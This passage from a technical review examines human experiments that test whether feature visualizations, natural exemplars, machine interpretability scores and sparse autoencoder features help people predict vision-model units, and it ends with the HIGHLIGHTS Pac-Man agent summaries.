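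They recruited 191 people on Prolific, another crowdsourcing site, and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance. The remaining 174 had been randomly assigned to one of four conditions: the older method, MACO with the mask, MACO without it, or no visualizations. Each visualization group saw four synthetic images per trial. Everyone did 57 trials, covering 19 units in each of three networks: the convolutional networks VGG16 and ResNet50, and a vision transformer (ViT). All the units came from the output layer, so each stood for a known class, such as peacock, broccoli or computer mouse.

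Fel and colleagues first used the original placement of the squares in a pilot with 42 people. Participants without visualizations were right in 83% of trials, because the square that preserved the activation had often landed on the background, which made the answer obvious. For the main study, the researchers moved that square to an object of another class or to a different part of the same object. In Zimmermann's experiment on intermediate units, people without references scored only 60% with the original placement, which shows how much the baseline depends on the choice of units.

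The analysis used a logistic regression that allowed for differences between participants and between classes. Its results are differences in log-odds, where the odds are the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. The last column below converts these differences into accuracies for a hypothetical baseline of 60%.

| Visualizations shown | Log-odds above no visualizations | Odds multiplied by | Accuracy if the baseline were 60% |
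|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | 0.26 | 1.3 | 66% |
| MACO with mask | 0.69 | 2.0 | 75% |
| MACO without mask | 0.92 | 2.5 | 79% |

Both versions of MACO were significantly better than no visualizations (p < .0001). Both also significantly outperformed the older method, by 0.43 with the mask (p = .005) and 0.66 without it (p < .0001). The estimate was lower with the mask than without it, but not significantly. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) later paired a feature visualization with importance maps and asked people where the feature would be active in a new image.

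Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper models and that the older method does not. The second claim is too strong. Subtracting the reported differences gives a figure of 0.26 for the older method, about twice the standard error of the other comparisons, so the older method may well help a little. Zimmermann's rise from 60% to 67% is almost the same size, 0.30 in log-odds, although the units and networks were different. The two studies' estimates of the older method's effect differ less than their conclusions about it.

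People also found ViT significantly harder to predict than the other two networks. Fel and colleagues chose a regression in which this difference is constrained to be the same in every condition, including the one without visualizations. The difference could therefore arise because the effects of covering part of an image are harder to guess for ViT, rather than because its visualizations are harder to read. A regression that let the benefit of visualizations vary by network fitted almost equally well, so it remains unclear whether MACO helps more on some networks than on others.

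The improvement from MACO is large enough to suggest that the method of making synthetic images matters. But output units are a favorable case, because a participant who recognizes a peacock in the visualization only has to choose the copy in which the peacock is more visible. The word "peacock" might have helped just as much, and there may be no such word for a unit in the middle of a network. Fel and colleagues also did not test photographs, so their experiment can't show whether MACO does better than natural exemplars. They caution that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation, and that revealing a spurious feature may require an image unlike any natural photograph.

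## Nine vision models and harder test images

Most of the evidence so far about units in the middle of a network comes from one network, InceptionV1, and from query images at the extremes of each unit's range. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, by Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel, extends the task from Borowski's experiments to nine models and, for two of them, to less extreme queries. With natural references, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, but accuracy dropped sharply when the queries were less extreme.

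### Nine models that differ in four ways

The researchers wanted to know whether larger models, or models trained on more data, have units that people find easier to understand. There were two reasons to think they might. Models trained on larger datasets make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on the same features of the picture. Larger models also have more units, whereas a small network may have to represent several unrelated features with the same units, which researchers call superposition. A unit that responds to both cats and cars is hard to explain with any set of pictures.

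They chose models that differ in size, architecture, training data and adversarial robustness.

| What differs | Models compared |
|---|---|
| Size | From GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million) |
| Architecture | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50 and DenseNet-201 for width and depth; ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B for the type of building block |
| Training data | ResNet-50 and ViT-B, each against a CLIP version |
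| Adversarial robustness | ResNet-50 against Robust ResNet-50 |

GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1. CLIP models learn to match pictures with their captions. The two in this study learned from 400 million examples, compared with about one million for the ordinary versions. An adversarially robust model has had extra training so that tiny pixel changes designed to mislead it do not alter its answer.

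Some of these comparisons change more than one thing. The CLIP versions, for example, differ from the ordinary ones in both their training task and the amount of training data. The range of sizes is also limited, since the largest model has only about 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel thought the largest vision model of the time was unlikely to change the overall findings much, but they could not test it because its developers had not released it.

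### Units, participants and rejected answers

The researchers drew 84 units at random from each model. They picked a layer first and then a unit within it, because later layers usually contain more units and would otherwise have dominated the sample.

The researchers chose 84 units per model based on a pilot study in which the first authors and other members of their laboratory judged units from GoogLeNet and Robust ResNet-50. The two models differed by 10 percentage points on average, and the standard deviation between units was 15 points. The researchers decided that a 10-point difference would matter in practice, and calculated that they needed about 86 units per model to detect it reliably. They settled on 84 because the numbers then worked out evenly. With 30 answers per unit and 40 trials per person, they needed 84 × 30 / 40 = 63 participants.

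The experiment could therefore easily miss small differences. If units vary as much as they did in the pilot, each model's average has a margin of error of about three points, and the difference between two models has one of four to five points.

Each trial showed nine strongly and nine weakly activating references, as in the largest display that Borowski and colleagues used. The photographs came from ImageNet's training set, which is more than twenty times as large as the validation set that Borowski and colleagues drew from. For each unit, the strong references came from the 180 most strongly activating photographs, and the strong queries came from the next 20. These queries were in roughly the top 0.02% of photographs, compared with the top 0.2% in the earlier work, so the standard version of the task used even more extreme queries.

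The participants were experienced Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. They had to solve a set of practice trials before starting and received feedback after every answer. The researchers recruited until 63 people had passed the quality checks for each model and type of reference. They rejected people who missed more than one of five obvious trials, spent less than 15 seconds on the instructions, finished implausibly fast or slowly, or chose the same position on the screen more than 90% of the time.

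Over 1,900 people gave 133,310 responses, of which 76,000 passed these checks. Of the 57,310 rejected responses, 10,570 failed only because the worker had already taken part. The other rejected responses, about a third of the total, came from people who seemed inattentive or had not understood the task, so the published scores come from the more careful workers. This probably matters little for comparisons between models, because the same checks applied to all of them.

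There was no group without references, so the only baseline was the 50% expected from guessing. For this reason, Colin and colleagues later challenged comparing raw scores across models.

### Old and new models score about the same

With natural references, all nine models scored around 80%, and most of the differences between them were not statistically significant. The models' accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs ranged from about 60% to 85% but had no visible relationship with how well people could predict their units. Models whose classifications were more like people's did not have more predictable units either.

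ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B, the most recent designs, scored lower than GoogLeNet, the oldest. The researchers write on their project page that GoogLeNet "is still more interpretable than eight state-of-the-art vision models". That is too strong, because few of the differences were significant. The data make it unlikely that scale brings a large benefit within the range tested, but newer models could be slightly worse than older ones or about the same.

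Synthetic references were less helpful than natural ones for all seven models Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested them on. The researchers left out the two vision transformers, ViT-B and its CLIP version, because the usual method did not produce coherent images for them. Another group had published a method that did, but it worked only with large amounts of noise added to the image, which the researchers thought amounted to searching at random for images that activate the unit.

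For the other models, they tried to give each unit the best synthetic images the method could produce. The method includes a term that makes the images differ from one another, and they set its strength separately for each unit, which Borowski and colleagues had not done. A program searched for the highest strength at which the synthetic images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did. This makes poorly chosen strengths a less likely explanation for the advantage of natural references. But other parts of the method had been developed mainly on GoogLeNet, so these models may still have been at a disadvantage.

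With synthetic references, the robust ResNet-50 did better than the ordinary one, and significantly better than every other model except GoogLeNet. Researchers had expected something like this because the fine-grained patterns that optimization tends to produce can also mislead an ordinary network. A robust network responds less to such patterns, so the optimization has to produce something more visible. Even for this model, natural references helped people far more than synthetic ones.

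Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 3. With natural references, confident answers were more often correct for almost all the models. With synthetic references, this was true for at most two models, so confidence was little guide to whether an answer was right.

People's accuracy varied much more between individual units than between whole models, and the researchers could explain little of this variation. Neither responding to one small area of a picture nor responding to very few pictures predicted people's accuracy on a unit, though the researchers had thought either property might make a unit easier to understand. Layer position clearly mattered only in the two CLIP models, where people did better on later layers. The rank correlation between a layer's position and its score was 0.39 for the CLIP ResNet-50, 0.64 for the CLIP ViT-B, and between −0.16 and 0.28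 for the other seven models.

### Queries from further down the ranking

For ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50, the researchers repeated the experiment with less extreme queries. They took strong queries from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of a unit's activations and weak queries from the matching percentiles at the low end. The references still came from the extremes. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do.

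With natural references, accuracy fell steeply from the extreme queries to the 99th percentile, and fell further on the harder queries. Almost every unit followed this order. With synthetic references, which the researchers tried only on ResNet-50, accuracy fell close to the 50% expected from guessing. In the paper's text, this fall follows the move to the 99th percentile, but the chart labels the same result "hard", the name for the 95th, so it is unclear whether moving to the 99th was enough to cause it.

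The move to the 99th percentile, which the researchers describe as making the task only slightly harder, is a larger change in rank than it sounds. The original strong queries were among the top 200 photographs, while more than 10,000 photographs activate a unit more strongly than one at the 99th percentile. The difference in activation between the two queries may also shrink considerably. If a unit's activations followed a bell curve, this difference would fall by about a third at the 99th percentile, just over half at the 95th and about 70% at the 85th. Even someone who understands the unit well can therefore be expected to lose some accuracy.

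Yet even the hardest queries were easier than typical pairs of photographs. A weak query from the 15th percentile and a strong one from the 85th are 70 percentile points apart. Two photographs drawn at random are 33 points apart on average, and only 9% of random pairs are more than 70 points apart. The standard score of about 80%, like Borowski's 92%, is therefore a poor estimate of how well people would do on ordinary pairs.

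A high score in the standard task did not reliably show that people understood a unit more broadly. The drop in a unit's score was not strongly related to its original score, so some units that seemed easy to interpret became hard when the queries changed. Noise may explain part of this, since each score rests on about 30 answers. The researchers also discovered that, because of an oversight, only 63 of the 80 units in this comparison were the same at every level of difficulty. When they analyzed those 63 alone, accuracy still fell rapidly.

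### Knowing the peak and knowing the whole response

The harder task might be unfair if a unit responded to one kind of image at the top of its range and another kind further down. Suppose a unit responds very strongly to a small group of cat photographs and moderately to a much larger group of car photographs. References from the top would show only cats, so nobody could use them to recognize a car as the stronger query. A graph of the unit's activations might then have a separate peak, or mode, for each group.

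The researchers therefore plotted the activations of 15 randomly chosen units. Each graph had a single peak and tapered smoothly towards the extremes. They concluded that the harder queries probably belonged to the same kind of behavior as the references, which would make the task fair.

This check is fairly weak evidence. The 15 units came from GoogLeNet, whereas the harder task used two versions of ResNet-50. More importantly, a unit whose activations form a single peak may still respond to more than one thing, because the activations for cats and cars, for example, would merge into one smooth curve if they overlapped enough. To find out whether the same feature drives strong and moderate responses, someone would have to look at the photographs, or change them and measure the effect.

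Accuracy may have fallen for at least three reasons. People may have only a rough idea of the feature, which is good enough to recognize it in extreme cases but not in milder ones. The unit may respond to other things that the references do not show. Or the two queries may be too similar in activation for anyone to tell apart by eye. A further study could keep the harder queries and take some references from the middle of the activation range. If accuracy rose, information missing from the original references would be a large part of the problem.

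The first two reasons have much the same consequence for someone using the explanation. Nine photographs from the top of the ranking may help them guess which other photographs belong there, but they are a poor guide to the rest of the unit's response. Geirhos and colleagues had already shown mathematically that a unit's extremes cannot guarantee correct predictions about what lies between them. The harder task adds evidence that people predict these intermediate responses poorly for ordinary units from trained networks, not only for specially constructed ones.

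A researcher who looks at the images that activate a unit most strongly might call it a "dog face detector". That label could be accurate for a few hundred photographs out of a million and still give little information about the moderate activations that make up most of what the unit passes on to later layers.

### From human answers to simulated participants

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel spent around $12,000 on testing people, and estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in the same way would cost about $25,000. Because of this expense, they published their data as *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), so that others could develop automatic measures and check them against people's answers. The dataset covers 767 units and includes the images and each participant's choice, confidence and reaction time. The first release had over 120,000 responses, somewhat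 fewer than the final paper, and over 69,000 of them passed the checks.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, David Klindt and colleagues used the data to test a program that simulates a participant. The program compares each query with the nine strongly activating photographs, keeps the highest similarity for each query, and chooses the query with the higher value. The AUC of 0.71 mentioned earlier was for early layers of ResNet-50. The program matched people less well in later layers, where units tend to respond to more abstract properties.

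The same group also tested the program on harder, less extreme queries, using a network trained on small images in ten classes. The program's accuracy fell as the queries became less extreme, whether it judged similarity by average color, by the perceptual measure LPIPS or by whether two images had the same label. A participant who only matched pictures would therefore also do worse on harder queries. This is consistent with matching as an explanation of the human results, but does not prove that people were matching.

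A closer match to people came from Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024). Their program uses the weakly activating references too, and averages the similarities instead of taking the highest. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a query q and a set of references E, and write E⁺ and E⁻ for the strong and weak references. The program first calculates how much more a query resembles the strong references than the weak ones:

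Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

It does this for the strong query q⁺ and the weak query q⁻, and converts the difference into a probability of answering correctly:

p = σ(α · [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. If both queries lean equally towards the strong references, p is 50%, which is chance. If the strong query leans towards them more than the weak one does, p is higher. The constant α controls how quickly p rises, and the researchers set it using human scores for 5% of the units. The average of p over 20 trials is the unit's "machine interpretability score".

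The program measures similarity with DreamSim, which compares two images by the responses of several large vision networks. DreamSim's developers adjusted it to match people's judgments of which images look alike.

The machine scores correlated with human accuracy at 0.98 when the researchers averaged over each model's units. This comparison included harder versions of the task for two models, which probably raised the correlation by spreading out the scores. Across individual units, the correlation was 0.80. Each unit's human score is noisy because it comes from about 30 answers, and the researchers estimated that this noise alone would limit the correlation to about 0.82. With LPIPS in place of DreamSim, the correlation across units was only about 0.5.

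A correlation with existing data could partly reflect choices made while developing the measure, so the researchers also tested it on new units. They selected the 42 untested units with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest from each of two models, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The average machine score was 0.99 in the high group for both models, and 0.63 and 0.59 in the low groups. They then recruited 236 people, whose accuracy on the task was close to the machine scores. Accuracy on randomly chosen units fell between that of the high and low groups. The correlation between machine scores and human accuracy was 0.85 across the new units.

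### What the success of a similarity rule reveals

This program, like Klindt's, uses only the similarity between images, yet it predicts which units people will find easy almost as well as the noise in the data allows. A high human score may therefore mean little more than that a unit's most strongly activating photographs look alike and differ from its weakly activating ones.

Zimmermann and colleagues also calculated machine scores for an untrained ResNet-50, and the average was already above chance. Many of the units seemed to depend on color. Someone could pick the correct query for such a unit by noticing, for example, that the references are all green.

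This does not show that people solve the task by matching. A participant who works out that a unit responds to feathers, and then looks for feathers in the queries, will also do best on units whose references look alike, because their common feature is easier to find. The correlation of 0.80 compares average scores for units, and two observers can have the same average while making mistakes on different trials. DreamSim also measures more than superficial resemblance. Its networks can recognize objects and textures, so it may detect some of the same features that a person would name.

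The result does show that the task can't distinguish these two kinds of participant. An experiment could distinguish them by using queries for which similarity gives the wrong answer, such as a photograph that resembles the references but lacks the feature that activates the unit. The occlusion task in the previous section partly did this, because its two queries were almost identical. References helped people much less in that task.

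In the largest comparison of models so far, Zimmermann and colleagues calculated machine scores for more than 70 million units from 835 models. The models' averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet ranked highest. Models that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. The human experiment on nine models had been too small to establish such a trend for natural references. If the machine score mainly measures how alike a unit's top photographs look, then better classifiers tend to have units with more varied top photographs. Those units might be harder to understand, or they might respond to something more abstract that people could still grasp with a different kind of explanation.

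The researchers hope developers will eventually train models to have high machine scores, but they warn that such models might score well and still be hard for people to understand.

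## Pointing to and describing sparse autoencoder features

People can succeed at the forced-choice task by matching pictures or by ruling out the wrong query. Colin and colleagues measured how well people do by ruling out alone. They then replaced the forced choice with two tasks that have no wrong option to rule out. People either point to where a feature is active in a new image or describe the feature in words. In the pointing task, most clicks landed in the right area for all six models. But nobody did this task without an explanation, so it is unclear how much the explanations helped.

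### How far elimination goes

People still scored above 50% in the control experiment with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking. For ResNet-50, the 95% interval for accuracy was 58.1 to 62.0% (62 people, 2,480 trials). For the vision transformer ViT-B/32, it was 51.3 to 55.9% (46 people, 1,840 trials).

The paper illustrates the shortcut with a unit whose weak references make it obvious that it is not a corn detector, so a participant can reject a query that shows corn even if she has no idea what the strong references have in common. The table gives the figures behind the paper's claim that the ranking of the two networks reverses.

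| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with strongly activating references | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with middling references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Gain over that baseline (points) | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Share of headroom | 57.5% | 56.9% |

ViT-B/32 leads by 3.4 points on the gain, and ResNet-50 leads by less than one point on the share of headroom. Neither lead is reliable, because each of the four accuracies has a margin of error of at least about two points, which gives the difference between the gains a margin of about four. The original ranking was no more reliable, because it rested on a three-point difference in a study too small to detect a difference of that size. The control does support the narrower conclusion that raw scores from this task are not comparable across networks, since the two baselines differ by about six points, which is more than the margin of error.

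The baselines are hard to interpret. Participants presumably took the middling photographs for real clues and tried to match them to a query, which would have pushed their accuracy towards chance. They might have done better with only the weak references on the screen. But some of their success may have come from the queries alone, if strongly activating photographs tend to look more distinctive. A group that saw no references would have tested this. Subtracting the baseline also assumes that elimination raises accuracy by the same amount when the strong references are informative, but someone who already recognizes the right query gains nothing by ruling out the other.

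Whether elimination is an artifact is debatable. A person who rules out the corn uses correct information about the unit to make a correct prediction. For some units, such as the one that seemed to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes, the low end of the range is as informative as the high end. But "not corn" describes almost every photograph. It helps in this task only because the experimenters took the weak query from the same end of the ranking as the weak references, and it would not help anyone choose between two photographs without corn.

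### Matching the categories

An earlier project by the same group also used the forced choice but tried to remove the shortcut. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in 2024 as *Local vs distributed representations*, compared single neurons with directions that combine many neurons.

The researchers started from 80 neurons in ResNet-50. For each one, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most strongly and recorded how the whole layer responded to them. They then used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates the table of activations A by the product of two smaller tables:

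A ≈ UW, where U and W contain no negative numbers

Each row of W is a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across the layer's neurons, and the set of directions is called a dictionary. Each row of U gives the amount of every direction in one photograph. For each neuron, the researchers kept the direction that was most often the strongest in its photographs. For example, if a neuron responds to both cats and cars, the chosen direction might represent only cats.

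Of the 481 people who took part, 392 completed the experiments successfully. Each judged either neurons or directions. The first experiment used weakly activating images in the usual way. In the second, the researchers looked for weakly activating images with the same ImageNet labels as the strongly activating reference images. When they could not find enough, they used broader categories from WordNet, a hierarchical database of words. A third experiment used the same label matching on another network, VGG16.

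| Network and weakly activating images | Neurons | Directions | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual selection | 78.8 ± 1.5% | 83.5 ± 1.4% | 4.7 |
| ResNet-50, matched categories | 76.2 ± 1.6% | 85.1 ± 1.4% | 8.9 |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1 ± 1.6% | 81.5 ± 1.5% | 4.4 |

(The ranges are 95% intervals.)

With matched categories, accuracy fell by less than three points for neurons and rose slightly for directions. It should have fallen much more if people had relied heavily on ruling out categories. Ruling out categories may help little when the strong references are informative, or people may still have been able to do it despite the matching. After looking through the trials, the researchers judged that they had only partly solved the problem.

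People did significantly better with directions in all three experiments. This is partly expected, because sorting a mixed set of photographs into groups and keeping the most common theme makes the references look more alike, which makes the task easier. Colin and colleagues describe the score as a measure of how visually coherent the images are. One direction also covers only part of what the neuron responds to, so a full account of the neuron would need several directions. Still, the result shows that people find it easier to generalize to a new photograph from examples of a direction than from examples of a neuron.

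Accuracy for directions was higher in deeper layers, with correlations between depth and accuracy of 0.35 in ResNet-50 and 0.38 in VGG16. The correlations for neurons were weaker and not significant after correction for multiple tests.

Using directions instead of neurons also changed the comparison between networks. ResNet-50 and VGG16 scored about the same on neurons, but ResNet-50 scored 3.6 points higher on directions. The reported p-value of 0.016 corresponds to a one-sided test, and a lead this small might disappear with a different sample of about 80 neurons.

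The 2024 version also claimed that the network relied more on the directions than on the neurons. To test this, the researchers set the activation along a neuron or direction to zero and measured how much the network's score for a class fell. The revised paper reports no significant difference for ResNet-50 and a slightly larger drop for directions in VGG16.

People's opinions also favor features over neurons. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated visualizations of raw neurons and sparse autoencoder features without knowing which were which. Both groups judged the features more interpretable in every layer of a vision transformer. However, they only answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether a visualization was interpretable and briefly explained why, and the study didn't test whether they could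 predict anything.

### The pointing and describing tasks

In their 2026 comparison of six vision transformers, Colin and colleagues gave up both single neurons and the forced choice. A vision transformer divides a picture into square patches, usually 196 in this study, and represents each patch as a list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild this list from a few active parts. For a patch with numbers x, the type used here calculates

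z = TopK(W₁(x − b)), x̂ = W₂z + b

The first step computes a value for each of 7,680 features (3,840 for the smallest model), keeps the 38 largest values and sets the rest to zero. The second step combines the active features into x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and b to bring x̂ as close to x as possible. Researchers hope that each feature will represent a single thing, because so few are active at once.

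The features are an imperfect inventory of what a model represents. They accounted for 71% to 90% of the variance in the original numbers, depending on the model. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder from a different random start, about half of the CLIP and DINOv3 features and 84% of the DINOv2 features had a close match in it. Dropping the unmatched features changed each model's typical pointing score by at most 3.3 points, so this instability probably does not explain the differences between models.

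Two of the models, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which are trained for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images and text. To compare similar features across models, the researchers took one photograph from each of 559 broad ImageNet classes. For each photograph, they selected the three features that mattered most to the model's prediction. This gave each model 1,677 trials and between 545 and 1,305 different features.

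In every trial, the explanation of the feature consisted of a synthetic image made by MACO, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and a heatmap for each photograph. The heatmaps came from RISE, which repeatedly hides random parts of an image and records how the feature's activation changes. In the pointing task, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be. The researchers call the resulting score localizability. In the describing task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

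The researchers scored the descriptions' "semanticity" with two automatic measures, plausibility and agreement. For plausibility, a CLIP model, which compares text with images, rated how well each description fit small crops from the feature's nine photographs. For agreement, a language model rated how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. Neither measure tests whether someone could use a description to predict the feature's activation in a new image.

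The researchers recruited about 440 people and analyzed about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks. Colin and colleagues report 228 participants, about 40 per model, in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a conference abstract that covers only the pointing task.

### Turning a click into a score

A click scores well if it lands on a part of the photograph where the heatmap is high. Heatmaps differ in shape, though. One feature may be active in a small spot and another across half the picture, so the researchers adjusted for this. Let p be the share of pixels with a heatmap value no higher than the clicked one, and let m be the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score s is

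s = 0.5 · p / m, if p is below m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

A click on a pixel with the average value scores 0.5, and a click on the pixel with the highest value scores 1. Suppose a small bright region raises the average above 70% of the pixels, so m = 0.70. A participant clicks near the edge of that region, on a pixel that exceeds 91% of the others. Her score is 0.5 + 0.5 · (0.21 / 0.30) = 0.85. A click on a pixel at the 35th percentile would have scored 0.25.

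Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level, but random clicking would not usually average 0.5. A random click is equally likely to land at any percentile. Clicks below m average 0.25 and clicks above it average 0.75, so the overall average is 0.75 − m/2, which equals 0.5 only when m is 0.5. The average is 0.40 in the example and 0.30 for a more concentrated feature with m = 0.90. The score expected from guessing therefore still depends on the feature, which is a version of the problem the new score was meant to solve. Guessing scores lower on models with more concentrated features, so the raw scores understate those models' lead over guessing.

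### Six models compared

The table gives each model's median for the three main measures, along with average confidence. The second row shows how the same clicks score against heatmaps from another method, HSIC.

| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizability, RISE (%) | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Localizability, HSIC (%) | 69.2 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 72.4 | 72.2 | 57.8 |
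| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

The localizability percentages are scores, not shares of correct answers. Descriptions paired with images of other features averaged 0.19 for plausibility, so people's descriptions fitted better than random ones for every model.

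Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are less interpretable than supervised models of the same size. ViT-B, a supervised model, scored above all four foundation models on pointing and on both measures of description. But it is the only supervised model of that size in the study, so the result may be particular to ViT-B. The smaller supervised model, ViT-S, scored about the same as CLIP and DINOv3 on pointing. The design may also favor supervised models, because the researchers used ImageNet labels to choose the photographs and ImageNet classification to decide which features mattered.

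The scores also depend on the choice of heatmap. With HSIC, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, and DINOv3 and CLIP overtake ViT-S. ViT-B stays first and DINOv2 and SigLIP stay in the last two places, which fits the researchers' claim that the broad order survives, but supervised models no longer have a general advantage. Scores were likely to drop somewhat because participants had studied RISE heatmaps. Both methods estimate where a feature is active by changing the image and watching the response, so neither provides an independent ground truth.

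DINOv2's mismatch between confidence and localizability is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems, because people rated their confidence in their descriptions, not in their clicks. It is more direct to compare confidence with the quality of the descriptions, on which DINOv2 ranked last for agreement and second to last for plausibility.

### What the pointing task leaves open

A participant might do well by clicking on the main object and ignoring the explanation. The researchers chose features that mattered to a model's prediction for a photograph, and these probably tend to lie on the object that gives the photograph its class. The instructions warned people that the feature might not concern the main object, but we can't tell from the warning how well clicking on that object would work. In the first occlusion experiment, a rule based on the main object did almost as well as people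 who saw references. No group clicked without seeing an explanation, so there is no no-example baseline from which to calculate a gain or a share of headroom for this task.

The models' scores might also differ because of where in the image their features appear. If ViT-B's most important features fall on the main object more often than SigLIP's, people would point to them more accurately even if they understood both models' features equally well.

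Another difficulty is that everyone saw the synthetic image, the photographs and the heatmaps together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. The heatmaps may have provided most of the help, since they show which part of each reference photograph to look for in the new one. The synthetic images may have added nothing. Separating these effects would require groups that saw only one or two of the three.

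Pointing also tests only whether participants can predict where a feature is active, not whether it is active or how strongly. For example, a participant might correctly point to a dog's ear but wrongly expect the same feature to respond to a cat's ear.

### Correlations across six models

Colin and colleagues also looked for properties of models that correlate with having interpretable features. The concentration of a model's features within an image correlated at 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. The match between a model and people on broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, correlated at 0.84 with localizability. Accuracy on ImageNet did not correlate significantly with any of the three scores.

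Six models are too few for firm conclusions. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and localizability was −0.48, with an approximate 95% interval of −0.93 to 0.54. Better classifiers could therefore have much less interpretable features, or somewhat more interpretable ones. The researchers' description of capability and interpretability as "orthogonal" is much stronger than these data support.

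The positive findings are also less secure than their p-values suggest. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.84 between localizability and broad similarity, but the published scores give 0.77, which has a p-value of about 0.10 with six models. The researchers also made 33 comparisons, testing 11 properties against three interpretability scores. Seven were significant, more than chance alone would usually produce, but the three scores largely rise and fall together, so they do not count as separate confirmations.

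A plausible explanation for the result for concentrated features is that a small bright spot on a heatmap shows people exactly what to look for. DINOv3, whose training encourages such features, scored almost nine points above DINOv2. That comparison is only suggestive because the two models also differ in other ways. A stronger test would be to train two otherwise identical models and encourage concentrated features in only one.

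### Predicting activation patch by patch

In a small study from September 2026, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues asked people to predict how strongly a feature would respond to images, including ones where it might not respond at all. They used two features of DINOv2 from an autoencoder trained on photographs of birds. One responded to tree branches and the other to water.

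Participants first saw five strongly activating photographs, each divided into a grid of 16 squares. A number on each square showed whether the feature's activation there was low (0), medium (1) or high (2). Participants wrote down what they thought the feature represented, then filled in the same kind of grid for ten new photographs, five that activated the feature strongly and five chosen at random. The researchers calculated the correlation between predicted and actual activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship.

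The average correlation was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, with standard deviations across participants of 0.15 and 0.31. Most participants had correctly named branches and water in the first part, so they could recognize the subject and still misjudge where and how strongly the feature would activate. Six of the 20 test photographs did not activate the feature in any square. Seven of the 16 people in the analysis marked all or nearly all of these six correctly, and the researchers found on inspection that those seven had written more detailed descriptions than the others.

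The survey's main purpose was to check an automatic method in which a language model does the same job from written captions of the squares. The language model scored higher than the average participant, at 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water. Across the 14 photographs with some activation, its scores correlated with people's at 0.62, but the 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so the relationship could be anywhere from weak to strong.

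The human scores are probably higher than they would be for typical features. The researchers picked the two features from among the most strongly activating ones, and both have everyday names. Of the 21 people they recruited, they also excluded those whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague, which removed some of the people who had understood least. Like the pointing task, this one had no group without examples. But it comes closer to testing knowledge of a feature's whole response, because participants had to predict low and medium activations as well as high ones. The task is also slow, taking participants 25 minutes on average for two features.

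## Highlight videos for choosing between Pac-Man agents

Examples of an agent's behavior are usually clips of its play instead of single images. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, showed people short videos of agents playing Pac-Man and asked which agent they would choose to play on their behalf. People picked the stronger agent more often when the clips showed high-stakes moments than when they came from random points or from the opening of a game. Participants did not have to predict what an agent would do. *From Actions to Words* (2025) still used the method as a baseline in its user study.

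### How much is at stake in a state

HIGHLIGHTS measures the importance of a state s as the gap between the agent's best and worst action values there:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

If Pac-Man is in an empty corridor and the agent's Q-values are 1,000 for going left and 990 for going right, the importance is 1,000 − 990 = 10, which is low because the choice hardly matters. At a junction with a ghost close by on the left, the values might be 900 for up, 870 for right and 120 for left, so the importance is 900 − 120 = 780.

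Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, had used the same formula, which they credit to Clouse, to decide when one program should advise another that was still learning. They reasoned that advice helps more in a game's tense moments than in its calm ones. They found that importance peaked only occasionally in a typical game of Pac-Man.

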